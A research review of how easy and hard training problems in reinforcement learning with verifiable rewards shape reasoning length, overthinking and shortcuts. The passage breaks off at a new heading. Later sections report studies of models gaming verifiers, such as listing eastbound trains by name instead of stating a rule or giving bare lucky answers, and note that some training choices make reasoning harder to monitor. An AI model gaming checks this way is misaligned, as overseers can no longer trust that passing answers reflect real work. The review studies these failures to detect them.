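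Bounhar and colleagues didn't include the control run needed to separate the two causes, which would train the same model only on hard problems under the same cap. In their second stage, responses kept getting shorter even though the problems were harder. This fits the cap explanation better, although the first stage may also have left the model with a lasting tendency toward short responses. After the easy-skewed stage, responses grew from 1,792 to 2,124 tokens on GSM-Plus, a set of simple word problems, where any direct shortening effect of easy problems should have been clearest.

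Other results also suggest that token caps shorten responses. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that responses became shorter in two models of eight and nine billion parameters, whose early responses sometimes reached the cap before giving an answer. Raising the cap to avoid this pressure may make the reasoning harder to oversee, because Xiong and colleagues found that higher caps during training made traces less monitorable in most domains.

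### Comparing mixes directly

A better test changes only the training problems. Liu, Yin and colleagues used GSPO to train a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct. Its responses became much shorter when they trained it only on a broad set of science and chart questions, but grew longer when they added 17,000 competition mathematics problems. They attribute this to the added problems needing more complex reasoning. The problems also differ in subject and format, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation. In a separate comparison that changed only the algorithm, the same model's responses grew under GRPO and shrank under GSPO.

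*Dynamics-Predictive Sampling for Active RL Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) avoids the problem of different subjects by drawing every batch from the same 7,500 MATH problems. It compares four ways of choosing them:

- uniform sampling
- dynamic sampling, which keeps only problems the model partly solves
- a cheaper method that predicts which problems the model will partly solve
- permanently dropping a problem once all the model's attempts at it are correct

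Both methods that concentrate on partly solved problems gave longer responses and better accuracy than uniform sampling. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on five mathematics tests was 53.9% with dynamic sampling and 54.5% with the predictive method, compared with 51.3% for uniform sampling. Dropping solved problems gave 50.8%, and with a seven-billion-parameter model it caused a sharp rise in length late in training. The paper's explanation is that the rule removed too many easy problems, and the model writes at great length when it can't solve those that remain.

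This is some of the clearest evidence that the mix affects length, but the lengths were measured on the training batches, which contained harder problems under some rules than under others. Any model gives longer responses to harder problems. Testing all the trained models on one fixed set of problems would show how much training had changed their response lengths.

### The case for hard problems and long reasoning

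Hard problems may simply need long responses. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer during training, and Liu and colleagues note that many researchers see this as a sign of developing skills such as self-reflection. Liu's team thinks GRPO's bias may explain part of the growth.

Wrong answers are longer, but this doesn't show that length causes errors. In *Re²*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) sampled 128 responses to each problem and found that longer ones were less accurate, even among attempts at the same problem. They then had the model continue from the beginnings of wrong responses, and for most of these, the first 20% was enough to substantially lower the chance of success. The long responses mostly came from early mistakes that the model failed to repair, so cutting them short wouldn't have made them correct.

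Nohara and colleagues tested more directly whether length helps by training models on the same problems with length penalties of different strengths. On many tests, accuracy was highest at an intermediate response length. Qwen3-4B-Base, for instance, reached 24.7% on AIME 2024 with about 6,600 tokens per response, but 19.5% with more than 12,000. On AIME 2025, the hardest of their mathematics tests, two of the three models kept improving as responses got longer, one from 27.4% to 35.6% and the other from 13.3% to 21.5%. A developer who trains a model to give shorter responses may therefore lose accuracy mainly on the hardest problems.

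Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, tested the role of hard problems using artificial logic puzzles. The model gets a list of facts and rules and must pick the one conclusion out of four that follows from them. A puzzle's depth is the length of its chain of inferences, so the experimenters can set this kind of difficulty exactly. Training on deeper puzzles consistently let the model solve deeper ones at test time, but the models trained at the greatest depths did no better than guessing on puzzles about three times as deep as those they trained on.

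They also compared three mixes and found that the number of training steps the model needed to reach 90% accuracy grew as a power of the depth.

| Training puzzles | Exponent | Increase in steps when depth doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Depth rises gradually to D | 1.33 | 2.5 times |
| Even mix of depths from 1 to D | 1.70 | 3.2 times |
| Depth D only | 2.36 | 5.1 times |

With the gradual curriculum, long reasoning appeared at a similar stage of training whatever the target depth. With the other two mixes, it appeared later and less regularly as the puzzles got deeper. Training only on hard puzzles delayed long reasoning, the opposite of what we would expect if more failure simply led to longer reasoning. This may be because a guess is right a quarter of the time, so a model that can't yet solve deep puzzles gets much of its reward from luck. Easier puzzles give it more chances to earn the reward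 by working through the steps.

The model eventually learned long reasoning it could use from the hard puzzles, but longer responses aren't always a sign of such learning. In *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), rewarding Qwen3 models for length produced longer responses, but as the responses kept growing, they tended to become more repetitive and circular. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* similarly links the longer responses that follow training on very hard problems to wordy filler.

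## Overthinking and wasted reasoning

Overthinking is reasoning that continues after it has stopped improving the answer. A long trace isn't necessarily overthinking, since a hard problem may need thousands of tokens of useful work. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes several forms of overthinking, such as very long responses to trivial problems and repeated checks of an answer that is already right. Overthinking is especially pronounced on questions with missing information. The measured amount of waste depends heavily on where the researcher decides the useful part of a trace ends.

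### Measuring waste

One way to measure overthinking is to count the text after the correct answer first appears. In *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) split each trace into sentences and check after each one whether a program can extract the correct answer. They treat the text after that point as only possible overthinking, because the right number may first appear in an unfinished calculation, and checking it may be worthwhile.

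Forcing early answers also works when the model is wrong. The experimenter cuts the trace short, inserts the marker that ends the thinking and makes the model answer immediately. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, did this after every sentence. Qwen3-4B changed its answer on only 32% of queries, and wrote 760 more tokens on average after the last change. But these figures combine very different tasks. Not counting brief flips, the model changed its answer about 1% of the time when choosing a software tool and about three quarters of the time on mathematics problems. Even on the mathematics problems, about half of its reasoning came after the final lasting change.

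A model may not have settled on the answer it is forced to give. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) cut traces at the same points and worded the request for an answer in two ways. The two wordings produced different answers 54% of the time when the cut came in the first tenth of a trace, and 16% of the time when it came in the final third.

Hu and colleagues report that accuracy typically rises with reasoning length, peaks and then falls. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) shows that such a fall can occur even when overthinking hasn't damaged any answers, because traces that finish are no longer counted. For example, if three of four running traces currently have the right answer and two of those three finish, accuracy among the remaining traces drops from 75% to 50%.

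Zhou and colleagues separated the two effects by following the same traces over time. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on MATH-500, accuracy among unfinished traces fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. Accuracy rose by 8.5 points on the traces that kept running, but the traces that finished were mostly correct, and their leaving the group lowered its accuracy by 16.8 points. Five other models showed the same two opposing effects.

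Models sometimes reach a right answer and then abandon it. Zhou and colleagues took 379 points where the 1.5-billion-parameter model had the right answer and let it continue four times from each. Accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on average, and at 348 of the points the model kept the right answer all four times. A perfect stopping rule, which would need to know the correct answers, would raise accuracy by only about two percentage points but save 39% of the tokens. In these small models, then, overthinking mainly wastes computation and reading time. Nohara and colleagues compared whole models on the same tests and found that intermediate lengths worked best, which is separate evidence that longer reasoning can reduce accuracy.

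### Underthinking

Underthinking is the opposite failure, in which a model abandons a promising line of reasoning before working it through. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) found that two reasoning models, QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1, switched approach more often on harder problems and in wrong answers. *SmartSwitch* (2025) also found that models switch prematurely more often as problems get harder.

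A trace full of abandoned attempts can be very long, so length alone can't distinguish underthinking from overthinking. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) tests for both. In one of its examples of underthinking, a model writes that it will search systematically, then marks its first attempt correct without checking it or exploring alternatives.

### How one reward reinforces useless checking

Wei and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers and proper formatting. As accuracy on AIME 2024 rose, the model used more checking words both before and after the correct answer first appeared. The extra checking before the answer may well be useful, but the checking afterwards suggests waste. However, the counts would also rise if responses got longer. Among rollouts on the same problem, successful ones repeated their answer more often than failed ones.

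This difference matters because GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. Suppose four of eight rollouts are correct, so each correct one has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If the correct rollouts repeat their answer three times on average and the wrong ones twice, the update reinforces 12 repetitions and discourages 8. The model learns to repeat itself even though repetition did not increase the reward. If correct and wrong rollouts repeated their answers equally often, the effects would cancel.

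Wei and colleagues' fix, dynamic rollout editing, creates a shorter version of a rollout during training:

1. Find the first sentence where the correct answer appears.
2. From there on, test each sentence as a stopping point by prompting the model for a final answer. Accept the first one where it gives the same correct answer and ends its thinking.
3. Delete the remaining thinking, generate a new final response and check that it is still correct.
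4. Add the edited version to the group with a score of 1. Correct originals score 0 and wrong rollouts score −1.

The original and its edited version start with the same text, so penalizing the whole original would also penalize the useful reasoning. The method therefore excludes the shared text from the original's update. It produced an acceptable edit for 87% of rollouts, so most contained removable text.

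The table gives averages over five tests of mathematics, science and coding.

| Starting model | Thinking tokens: start | After GRPO | After editing | Accuracy: start | After GRPO | After editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 17,407 | 16,739 | 12,545 | 71.8% | 71.5% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13,609 | 13,365 | 10,572 | 63.6% | 63.2% | 63.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 14,572 | 13,238 | 10,979 | 80.8% | 78.7% | 79.8% |

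Editing cut thinking by 22–28% with little change in accuracy. On a selection of AIME 2024 problems, most of the thinking removed came after the correct answer had appeared. But ordinary GRPO also shortened thinking slightly in all three models, which had already been trained to reason. The table is therefore good evidence that developers can remove this waste, but weaker evidence that GRPO creates it.

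### When a model commits to its answer

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, forced models to answer after every sentence of their reasoning. They define the commitment boundary as the point where the model's confidence jumps most. It came 43–68% of the way through the trace for gpt-oss-20b, depending on the test, but only 13–23% of the way through for gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. Its position depended more on the model family than on task difficulty. These figures exclude problems that the model could answer without reasoning, so they probably understate the waste on easy problems.

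They then changed a fifth of the numbers before the boundary in gpt-oss-20b's traces, and the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they changed a fifth of the numbers after it. Changing half of the numbers lowered these rates to 27% and 72%, so the later text can still affect the answer.

To stop the model at the boundary, Scalena and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. On MATH-500, stopping at the probe's first signal saved 39% of the text and kept 89% of the original accuracy. Waiting for five signals in a row saved 26% and kept 98%. The same probe did worse on logic puzzles, where it saved only 6% of the text and accuracy fell from 97% to 86%. Datta and colleagues used a similar probe on Qwen3-4B and saved about 500 tokens per query, with an accuracy loss of under 2%.

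Other estimates of when models commit vary widely:

- *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) finds that 41–52% of tokens come after the model first reaches its eventual answer. This counts a detour as waste even if the model abandons the answer and later returns to it.
- *The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026) samples several continuations of a partial trace. For 67–92% of problems, enough of them agree just 10% of the way through. The continuations may include further reasoning, so this agreement doesn't show that the rest of the trace was unnecessary.
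- *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) requires the forced answer to be correct at every later point too. By this stricter standard, models doing arithmetic usually commit near the end.

The commitment point is also much easier to find in hindsight than during generation. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) tested a rule for stopping during generation that did little better than chance on some tasks, because strong early preferences later flipped.

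Mo and colleagues found a similar problem with rules that stop reasoning once several forced answers agree. One rule that saved 32% of tokens stopped 216 times on an answer the model would later have abandoned. In 155 of those cases, the model would have gone on to correct a wrong answer. Stopping preserved a right answer in only 16. A rule based on the model's confidence in its answer worked better, saving 28% of tokens while losing 0.5 percentage points of accuracy. The best agreement rule lost 6 points for the same saving.

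### How length varies with difficulty

*Balancing the Reasoning Load* (Xia, Zhang and Wang, 2026) sampled ten attempts per problem and grouped the problems by pass rate. As problems got easier, responses first got longer and then shorter. Responses were clearly shorter on problems the model never solved than on those it solved about 20% of the time.

Xia and colleagues attribute the short failures to overconfidence on problems beyond the model's ability. Wrong answer keys could also contribute, because they make some easy problems with short solutions look impossible.

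### Changing the mix or changing the reward

To reduce overthinking, a developer can change the training problems and leave the reward alone, as Bounhar and colleagues did by keeping many moderately easy problems. However, easy problems can slow learning on hard ones. In *POPE*, adding a single unrelated easy problem made a model learn a hard problem much more slowly than training on the hard problem alone. Adding a closely related easy problem helped slightly.

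The alternative is to keep the problems and make the reward depend on difficulty. Xia and colleagues' method, DDPO, calculates the pass rate from the current group of rollouts, so its measure of difficulty stays up to date as the model improves. It then adjusts the reward according to:

z = (response length − average length of correct responses at that pass rate) / maximum length

On easy problems, the method subtracts *z* times the pass rate. On hard problems, it adds *z* times the amount by which the pass rate falls below the threshold between easy and hard (0.4 in the main run). If the maximum length is 12,800 tokens, a response 1,280 tokens longer than average has a *z* of 0.1, so it loses 0.09 on a problem with a 90% pass rate and gains 0.03 on one with a 10% pass rate. Limits on length keep the method from encouraging extremely short or long responses.

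DDPO also makes the model learn from groups that are all correct or all wrong. Shorter responses score higher in an all-correct group, while longer responses score higher in an all-wrong group, up to the length limit. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies these differences, so the model may learn to write more on problems it can't solve, whether or not the extra text is useful.

Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When2Think*, reward brevity only when the answer is correct. Their reward is

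- correct answer: 1 + λδ − α
- wrong answer: −α

Here α is 0.9 times a reference model's pass rate on the problem, and δ sets the size of the bonus for brevity. The factor λ is exp(−α × response length / reference model's average length). Doubling the response from the average length cuts λ from 0.41 to 0.17 on a problem that the reference model always solves, but only from 0.91 to 0.84 on one it solves a tenth of the time. The model can also skip the reasoning, which earns the full bonus if the answer is correct.

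The results come from different models and tests, so only the comparison within each row is meaningful.

| Method and test | Compared with | Tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy-skewed mix, then harder problems (Bounhar and colleagues), six tests | Starting model | 11,491 → 5,712 | 61.7% → 68.6% |
| DDPO on Qwen3-14B, six tests | GRPO | 6,324 → 5,560 | 65.5% → 67.3% |
| When2Think, AIME 2024 | Starting model | 14,195 → 10,236 | 46.0% → 56.0% |
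| When2Think, AIME 2024 | DeepScaleR-Preview | 8,473 → 10,236 | 58.0% → 56.0% |

(The When2Think rows count a problem as solved if at least one of three attempts is correct.)

The DDPO comparison is the most informative because it changes only the reward. DDPO saved about 20% of tokens on two smaller models, with slightly higher accuracy. The method is supposed to encourage longer reasoning on hard problems, but average length on AIME 2025 fell from 9,569 to 8,359 tokens.

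When2Think improves greatly on its starting model, but the difficulty-based reward may not be the reason. DeepScaleR-Preview was trained on the same problems without a reward for efficiency, and did about as well on AIME 2024 with fewer tokens. When2Think was more efficient on the easier GSM-Plus problems, where it used 1,052 tokens to DeepScaleR-Preview's 1,358 for similar accuracy. The starting model used 590 tokens there but was about six points less accurate.

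### Does the training mix cause overthinking?

None of these experiments varied the difficulty of the training problems and measured how much text followed the answer. Wei and colleagues didn't vary difficulty, and Bounhar and colleagues measured only total length. The claim that easy problems reduce overthinking is inferred from shorter responses, which could also result from a token cap or a loss of useful reasoning. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Difficulty-aware Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that the root cause may instead be a reward that gives full credit for a correct answer at any length. If so, overthinking could develop with any mix of easy and hard problems.

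The GRPO formula gives a partial prediction. With *k* correct rollouts out of N, the total push towards repeating an answer is √(k(N−k)) multiplied by the difference in average repetitions between correct and wrong rollouts. In the earlier example, with four correct out of eight and a difference of one repetition, the push is 4. With one or seven correct and the same difference, it would be 2.65. An easy problem therefore reinforces useless repetition more than a hard one with an equally uneven split only if the difference in average repetitions is larger for the easy problem.

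To test directly whether the difficulty of training problems affects overthinking, researchers could train copies of one model on different mixes of easy and hard problems, give all the copies the same new problems, and measure how much each copy writes after the correct answer first appears.

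## Shortcuts and right answers reached by wrong reasoning

The verifier in RLVR usually checks only the final answer, so training can reinforce bad reasoning that leads to a right answer, as well as useless text written after the answer. The risk should be greater on hard problems, because the model finds few sound solutions to them and a larger share of its right answers comes from luck.

### How luck crowds out sound reasoning

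Suppose a model solves a problem soundly in a share *s* of its attempts, and each unsound attempt still reaches the right answer with probability *g*. The pass rate is s + (1 − s)g, and the unsound share of the successes is

(1 − s)g / (s + (1 − s)g)

| Attempts that are sound | Unsound share of successes, if g = 2% | Unsound share of successes, if g = 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2% | 3% |
| 50% | 2% | 20% |
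| 5% | 28% | 83% |
| 1% | 66% | 96% |

The last column corresponds to guessing on a multiple-choice question with four options. The table assumes that a lucky guess is equally likely on easy and hard problems. The effect would be smaller if the answers to hard problems were harder to guess, such as long algebraic expressions. GRPO strengthens the effect by giving a single success in eight attempts an advantage of +2.65.

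Chen and colleagues studied Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, and found that the lower its initial pass rate on a problem, the worse the reasoning behind its correct answers tended to be. They had GPT-5-mini score that reasoning from 0 to 5.

One of their examples asks for the volume of the region where |x+y+z| + |x+y−z| ≤ 8 and x, y and z are not negative. The region is a prism with a base of area 8 and a height of 4, so the answer is 32. The model describes a flat square whose four corners are all outside the region. It gives the square's area as 256 (the correct area is 128), multiplies by an unjustified factor of 1/8 and gets 32. In another example, about pay for babysitting, the model adds up eight small numbers wrongly, adds 11 twice for no good reason and triples the total, which happens to give the correct answer of $132.

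### Training on easy, medium and hard problems separately

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* examines the effect of training a model on only one level of difficulty. The researchers sorted the MATH training problems by whether a model solved them in all, some or none of eight attempts, then ran GRPO on each set. The model could still learn from the hard set, because a problem that was never solved in eight attempts may be solved in a later one. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

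| Training problems | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 30.9% | 36.1% | 21.3% |
| All | 37.6% | 46.7% | 20.8% |
| Easy | 33.6% | 43.0% | 20.8% |
| Medium | 38.1% | 47.6% | 21.3% |
| Hard | 31.9% | 35.5% | 19.7% |

All three models performed about as well after training on hard problems as they had before, so on average the training was more ineffective than harmful.

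In a smaller table for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the paper reports 72.2% on MATH-500 after training on all problems and 65.0% after training only on hard ones. On AIME 2024, the scores are 10.0% and 3.3%, or three and one of the 30 problems. The hard-only scores in this table are probably a copying error, because they match the untrained model's scores on all five tests to two decimal places. The fuller results give 70.0% and 64.0% on MATH-500 and the same AIME scores, so training on all problems still produces higher scores on both tests.

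The small advantage of training on medium problems rather than the full dataset is much less certain. The paper's two tables give different scores for the same model trained on all the problems, and these differ by almost ten points on the AMC test (41.0% and 50.8%). The paper also defines "medium" in two ways, one of which includes problems the model always solves, so it is unclear whether the best-performing set left out both the easy and the hard problems or only the hard ones.

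### Training on a single problem

The main evidence that hard problems do damage comes from a second experiment, in which each run trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on copies of one problem. Each difficulty level had ten runs. Before training, the model scored 64.0% on MATH-500.

| Difficulty of the one training problem | Lowest MATH-500 score | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.0% | 66.3% | 68.6% |
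| Medium | 64.6% | 67.3% | 72.0% |
| Hard | 48.0% | 63.5% | 71.4% |

Training on an easy or medium problem never made the model worse. The two sets were similar in difficulty, with initial pass rates of 70–88% for the easy problems and 59–81% for the medium ones. The model never earned any reward on three of the hard problems, and those runs ended within about a point of the starting score. On the other seven, it learned to get the right answer almost every time. Four of these runs ended above the starting score and three below it, so learning to answer a hard problem was weak evidence that the model had learned any mathematics.

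The problem used in the best of the hard runs was probably mislabelled as hard. The model was already solving it 43% of the time when training began, so its eight failures during labelling must have been bad luck. But some hard problems do teach useful reasoning, since training on another problem with an initial pass rate near zero still raised the score to 70.2%.

The paper's main example of a harmful training problem is a geometry problem with two parallel lines, a 130° angle and a right angle. One of the rewarded responses was just `\boxed{40}`, with no reasoning. As the model trained on this problem, its average response shrank from 511 tokens to 46, mostly within the first 20 of 58 steps. Its accuracy fell from 65.0% to 48.4% on MATH-500 and from 39.8% to 25.3% on AMC. The model had learned to skip reasoning on every problem, including those that required it.

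GRPO's division by response length probably contributed to the model's shift to bare answers. An advantage of +2.65 spread over ten tokens gives each token 0.265, while the same advantage spread over a 500-token solution gives each token about 0.005. Hard problems usually lengthen responses, but in this run responses got shorter. Length dropped before accuracy did, and the paper suggests monitoring it during training as an early warning.

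It is less clear how common such shortcuts are. The paper says that the rewards on harmful hard problems often come from spurious patterns, but the bare answer of 40 is the only rewarded shortcut it shows. Most of its six other examples are responses that the verifier would mark wrong. In one, the model correctly finds that 64 weasels and 32 rabbits remain but doesn't add them to get 96. In another, it writes a correct program to compare the calories in a cake and a pan of brownies, then gives the program's output as 14 instead of 526. These examples are better evidence of why a simple problem can have a low pass rate than of how a model earns rewards by cheating.

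### What changed inside the model

The researchers also used a sparse autoencoder to look for changes in the model's internal activations. A language model's state at each token is a long list of numbers that people can't read directly. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild this list from a few active "features" out of a large set, here 24,576. Many features respond to a recognizable kind of text. Because a line of reasoning extends over many tokens, the researchers used a version that encourages some features to stay steady from one token to the next. They trained it once, on the model that had learned from all the problems, and applied it unchanged to the other models. They then scored each feature by how much more strongly it responded to a fixed list of reasoning words than to other text.

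In the single-problem runs, different difficulties strengthened different features:

- Easy problems strengthened features for finishing a calculation, such as the equals sign in "4 · 2 = 8", and for announcing a count, as in "There are 9 such numbers".
- Medium problems strengthened features for working through steps, such as "substituting" and "simplifying".
- Hard problems strengthened features for connecting words such as "therefore", "so" and "is", which the paper calls filler.

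This fits the idea that hard problems teach a model to sound as if it is reasoning. But when the researchers compared the models trained on whole sets of problems, they found 35 reasoning features that emerged only with hard training, compared with five for easy and four for medium. Some of the 35 seem useful for advanced proofs. One promotes words like "implies" and "conclude", another "denote" and "assume", and a third "achievable" and "constructions". The researchers take these as a sign that hard problems involve kinds of reasoning that easier ones don't.

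Both findings could be true, because hard training also suppressed more existing reasoning features than the other two kinds did. A model could pick up some vocabulary of proof while losing the routine steps it needs to finish one. But the evidence for new reasoning abilities is thin. Most of the 35 features have no interpretation in the paper, which says they are probably statistical artefacts. The scoring also depends on vocabulary, and a feature that responds to "therefore" can't show whether the conclusion follows. The line between reasoning and filler is partly a matter of judgement too. The paper counts connectives that introduce a conclusion as reasoning when medium problems strengthen them, but counts "therefore" as filler when hard problems strengthen it.

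### Turning hard problems backwards

If hard problems do harm because sound solutions are rare, one remedy is to rewrite the problems so that the model finds sound solutions more often. The paper's method replaces a number in the problem with an unknown *z*, reveals the original answer and asks for *z*. Each rewrite can be worded in two ways, so a problem with five numbers yields up to ten new problems.

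In the paper's example, *a* and *b* are the roots of x² − mx + 2 = 0, while a + 1/b and b + 1/a are the roots of x² − px + q = 0. The original problem is to find *q*, which is 9/2. One rewritten version replaces the 2 with *z*, and the task is to find *z* given that *q* is 9/2.

The 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 36.9% on the five tests after training on the rewritten problems, compared with 31.9% after training on the original hard problems. Training on the full dataset gave about the same result, 36.7%.

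But the method can introduce new errors. In the example, q = z + 2 + 1/z, so *z* can be 2 or 1/2. The answer key lists only 2, so a model that correctly finds 1/2 gets no reward. The numbers in a problem are also often small and easy to guess. Four of the six rewritten versions of this problem have the answer 1. Rewriting may therefore produce more lucky guesses as well as more sound solutions. The paper reports only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the reasoning improved.

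A second method keeps the hard problems and uses the reasoning features to adjust the training. It gives larger updates to tokens that precede big changes in those features. When all the attempts at a problem are right or all are wrong, it rewards the attempts that activate the features most. This method gave the highest average, 38.4%, but it looks like a risky trade for oversight because it directly rewards text that resembles reasoning. The paper acknowledges this risk and uses the feature reward only when the verifier scores all the attempts the same.

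### Hard problems that successes don't teach

In ordinary training on thousands of problems, the model seems to learn nothing from many of its lucky successes. Chen and colleagues call a hard problem unlearnable if the model gets it right at least once during training but still has a pass rate below 10% when its performance on other problems has levelled off. They trained each model three times and counted only problems that were unlearnable in all three runs. The table shows these as a percentage of all problems with an initial pass rate below 10%.

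| Model | Learned | Unlearnable | No success in at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 25.6% | 30.2% | 23.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 31.6% | 21.9% | 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.2% | 16.7% | 47.2% |

(The remaining problems changed category between runs.) The models trained on different datasets, so the differences between rows don't show an effect of size.

The unlearnable and learned problems all started with pass rates below 10%, but the reasoning behind the correct answers was already worse on the unlearnable ones. Training widened the gap by improving the reasoning on the learned problems while hardly changing it on the others. A low pass rate can therefore mean either that the model has a sound method but rarely carries it through, in which case reinforcement can strengthen the method, or that it has no method and occasionally gets the right answer by luck.

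More successes didn't help. Besides guaranteeing one correct attempt per update, Chen and colleagues tried several stronger measures, mostly on the smallest model:

- They trained on the unlearnable problems alone with 64 attempts at each.
- They fine-tuned the model on correct solutions written by a larger one.
- They added similar problems and simpler subproblems written by GPT-5.
- They used a curriculum that held back the unlearnable problems until the model had learned the rest.

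Training on subproblems was the most surprising failure. The model learned to solve the subproblems, sometimes faster than it learned ordinary hard problems, but still couldn't combine their solutions to solve the full problems. The curriculum improved neither the pass rate nor the reasoning on the unlearnable problems, and accuracy on other problems dropped when the second stage introduced the unlearnable ones.

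To find out why, Chen and colleagues calculated how a correct solution to each problem would change the model's weights, then compared the changes. Correct solutions to easy problems pushed the weights in similar directions, while correct solutions to unlearnable problems pushed them in directions unlike those for any other problem, even near-copies with different numbers. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model represents the unlearnable problems badly and that reinforcement learning can't easily repair this. In two models trained on a further 20 billion tokens before reinforcement learning, they found that the changes pointed in more similar directions, but they didn't test whether those models later learned the problems.

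Luck may explain much of the same evidence. If each correct answer comes from a different mistake, training has no common method to reinforce, and the updates from those answers won't agree with each other or with other updates. Luck fits less well with the failure of fine-tuning on a larger model's solutions, although Chen and colleagues also selected those solutions only by whether their final answers were correct.

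The single-problem runs seem to contradict these results, since the model did learn to answer seven of ten hard problems. But it may have memorized the answers, which is easier when every attempt in the batch is at the same problem. Chen and colleagues mention in a footnote that, when training went on for much longer, the reward on some unlearnable problems suddenly jumped while accuracy on other problems fell. It may therefore be a bad sign when a model starts solving a problem late in training after failing at it for a long time.

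### More shortcuts on harder tests

Besides making lucky guesses, a model can learn a reliable way to get credit without doing the task. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied this in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* using logic puzzles about trains. The model is given a list of trains, with each train's direction and facts such as the colours of its cars. It must find a rule that explains which trains travel east, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". A simple verifier checks only whether the rule gives every listed train the right direction, so the model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name.

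Helff and colleagues detect shortcuts by renaming the trains and cars and checking the same answer again. A real rule still works after the renaming, but a list of names fails. They tested 16 models and settings on puzzles at 20 levels of complexity and found 40 shortcuts at levels 1 to 10 and 458 at levels 11 to 20. GPT-5 Nano, a small model, produced about three quarters of them, but the others also took more shortcuts at the higher levels. Some shortcuts were obvious lists of names. Others looked like general rules but named particular cars, so a reader could easily mistake them for real solutions.

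Giving GPT-5 Mini more reasoning effort raised its shortcuts from 0 at the low setting to 32 at medium and 84 at high. The model also solved many more of the puzzles properly with the extra effort.

These results are about the difficulty of test puzzles, so they don't show that training on hard problems causes shortcuts. Helff and colleagues did run a training experiment, but they varied the verifier, training one copy of a seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on the puzzles with the simple verifier and another with the renaming check. With the simple verifier, the reward kept rising after about step 250 while the reward for real rules levelled off. No such gap appeared with the renaming check, so the shortcut needed a verifier that would accept it. Difficulty probably affects how soon a model finds a weakness in the verifier, since a model that can solve the puzzle properly gains nothing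 by cheating. But nobody has tested this by changing only the difficulty of the training puzzles.

### Problems that only look easy

Choosing easier problems doesn't remove the danger, because a shortcut can be the reason a problem has a high pass rate. In that case, *g* in the formula above is large. If a model reasons soundly in 30% of its attempts and a surface pattern gives the right answer in 87% of the others, the pass rate is 91%, but two thirds of the successes come from unsound reasoning.

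Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, found patterns that allow shortcuts in datasets that test theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. A typical question asks where a character in a story thinks an object is, after someone else has moved it. In a dataset called ExploreToM, two crude rules are enough to answer 87% of the questions without working out what anyone believes. For questions that ask for a room, the rule is to name the only room in the story or the one mentioned most prominently. For questions that ask for a container, it is to name the last one mentioned.

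Zhong and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on ExploreToM with reinforcement learning, then tested them on a different dataset, Hi-ToM.

| Model | ExploreToM accuracy | Hi-ToM accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | 49.5% → 93.2% | 38.5% → 31.3% |
| 7B | 62.0% → 94.3% | 43.6% → 35.3% |

The models did much better on the dataset they trained on and worse on the new one. An AI grader also gave their reasoning lower marks than the untrained model's. Models that learned to answer without reasoning did slightly better on ExploreToM, at about 96%, which suggests that the written reasoning contributed nothing. Ordinary supervised training produced similar gains and losses, so the problem comes from the data rather than from reinforcement learning. When Zhong and colleagues trained the 7B model on a dataset in which they had found no shortcuts, its accuracy on two other datasets rose from 67.5% to 70.4%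 and from 62.0% to 71.0%.

Hi-ToM also has a shortcut, since a simple rule about where the object was when a certain character left the scene answers 95% of its questions. The trained models may have done worse on Hi-ToM partly because the habits they learned from ExploreToM clash with that rule. The models' poor reasoning and the gains from cleaner data are therefore stronger evidence that ExploreToM's shortcuts are to blame than the lower Hi-ToM scores are.

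Hi-ToM also shows how a shortcut can reverse a difficulty scale. Its questions range from what one person thinks to what Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks. A model trained on them correctly answered over 95% of the most deeply nested questions but only 89.5% of the simpler ones, so pass rate would place those nested questions among the easiest in the set. In one trace, the model works out what Jack saw, then attributes the same belief to everyone in the chain without considering what Emma or Nathan knew.

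Zhong and colleagues didn't sort their training problems by pass rate, so the link to curriculum design is an inference. But the untrained models got about half to three fifths of the ExploreToM questions right, so a developer looking for problems of medium difficulty might well have kept many of them. The paper's own filter uses a language model to suggest crude rules from a small sample, turns each rule into a program and flags the dataset if any rule beats guessing by 20 percentage points on new questions. Four of the eight datasets failed this check or a similar one for telltale wording. The filter takes little enough compute to run alongside a measurement of pass rates, but it will miss shortcuts that the language model doesn't suggest.

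### Early commitment as a sign of a shortcut

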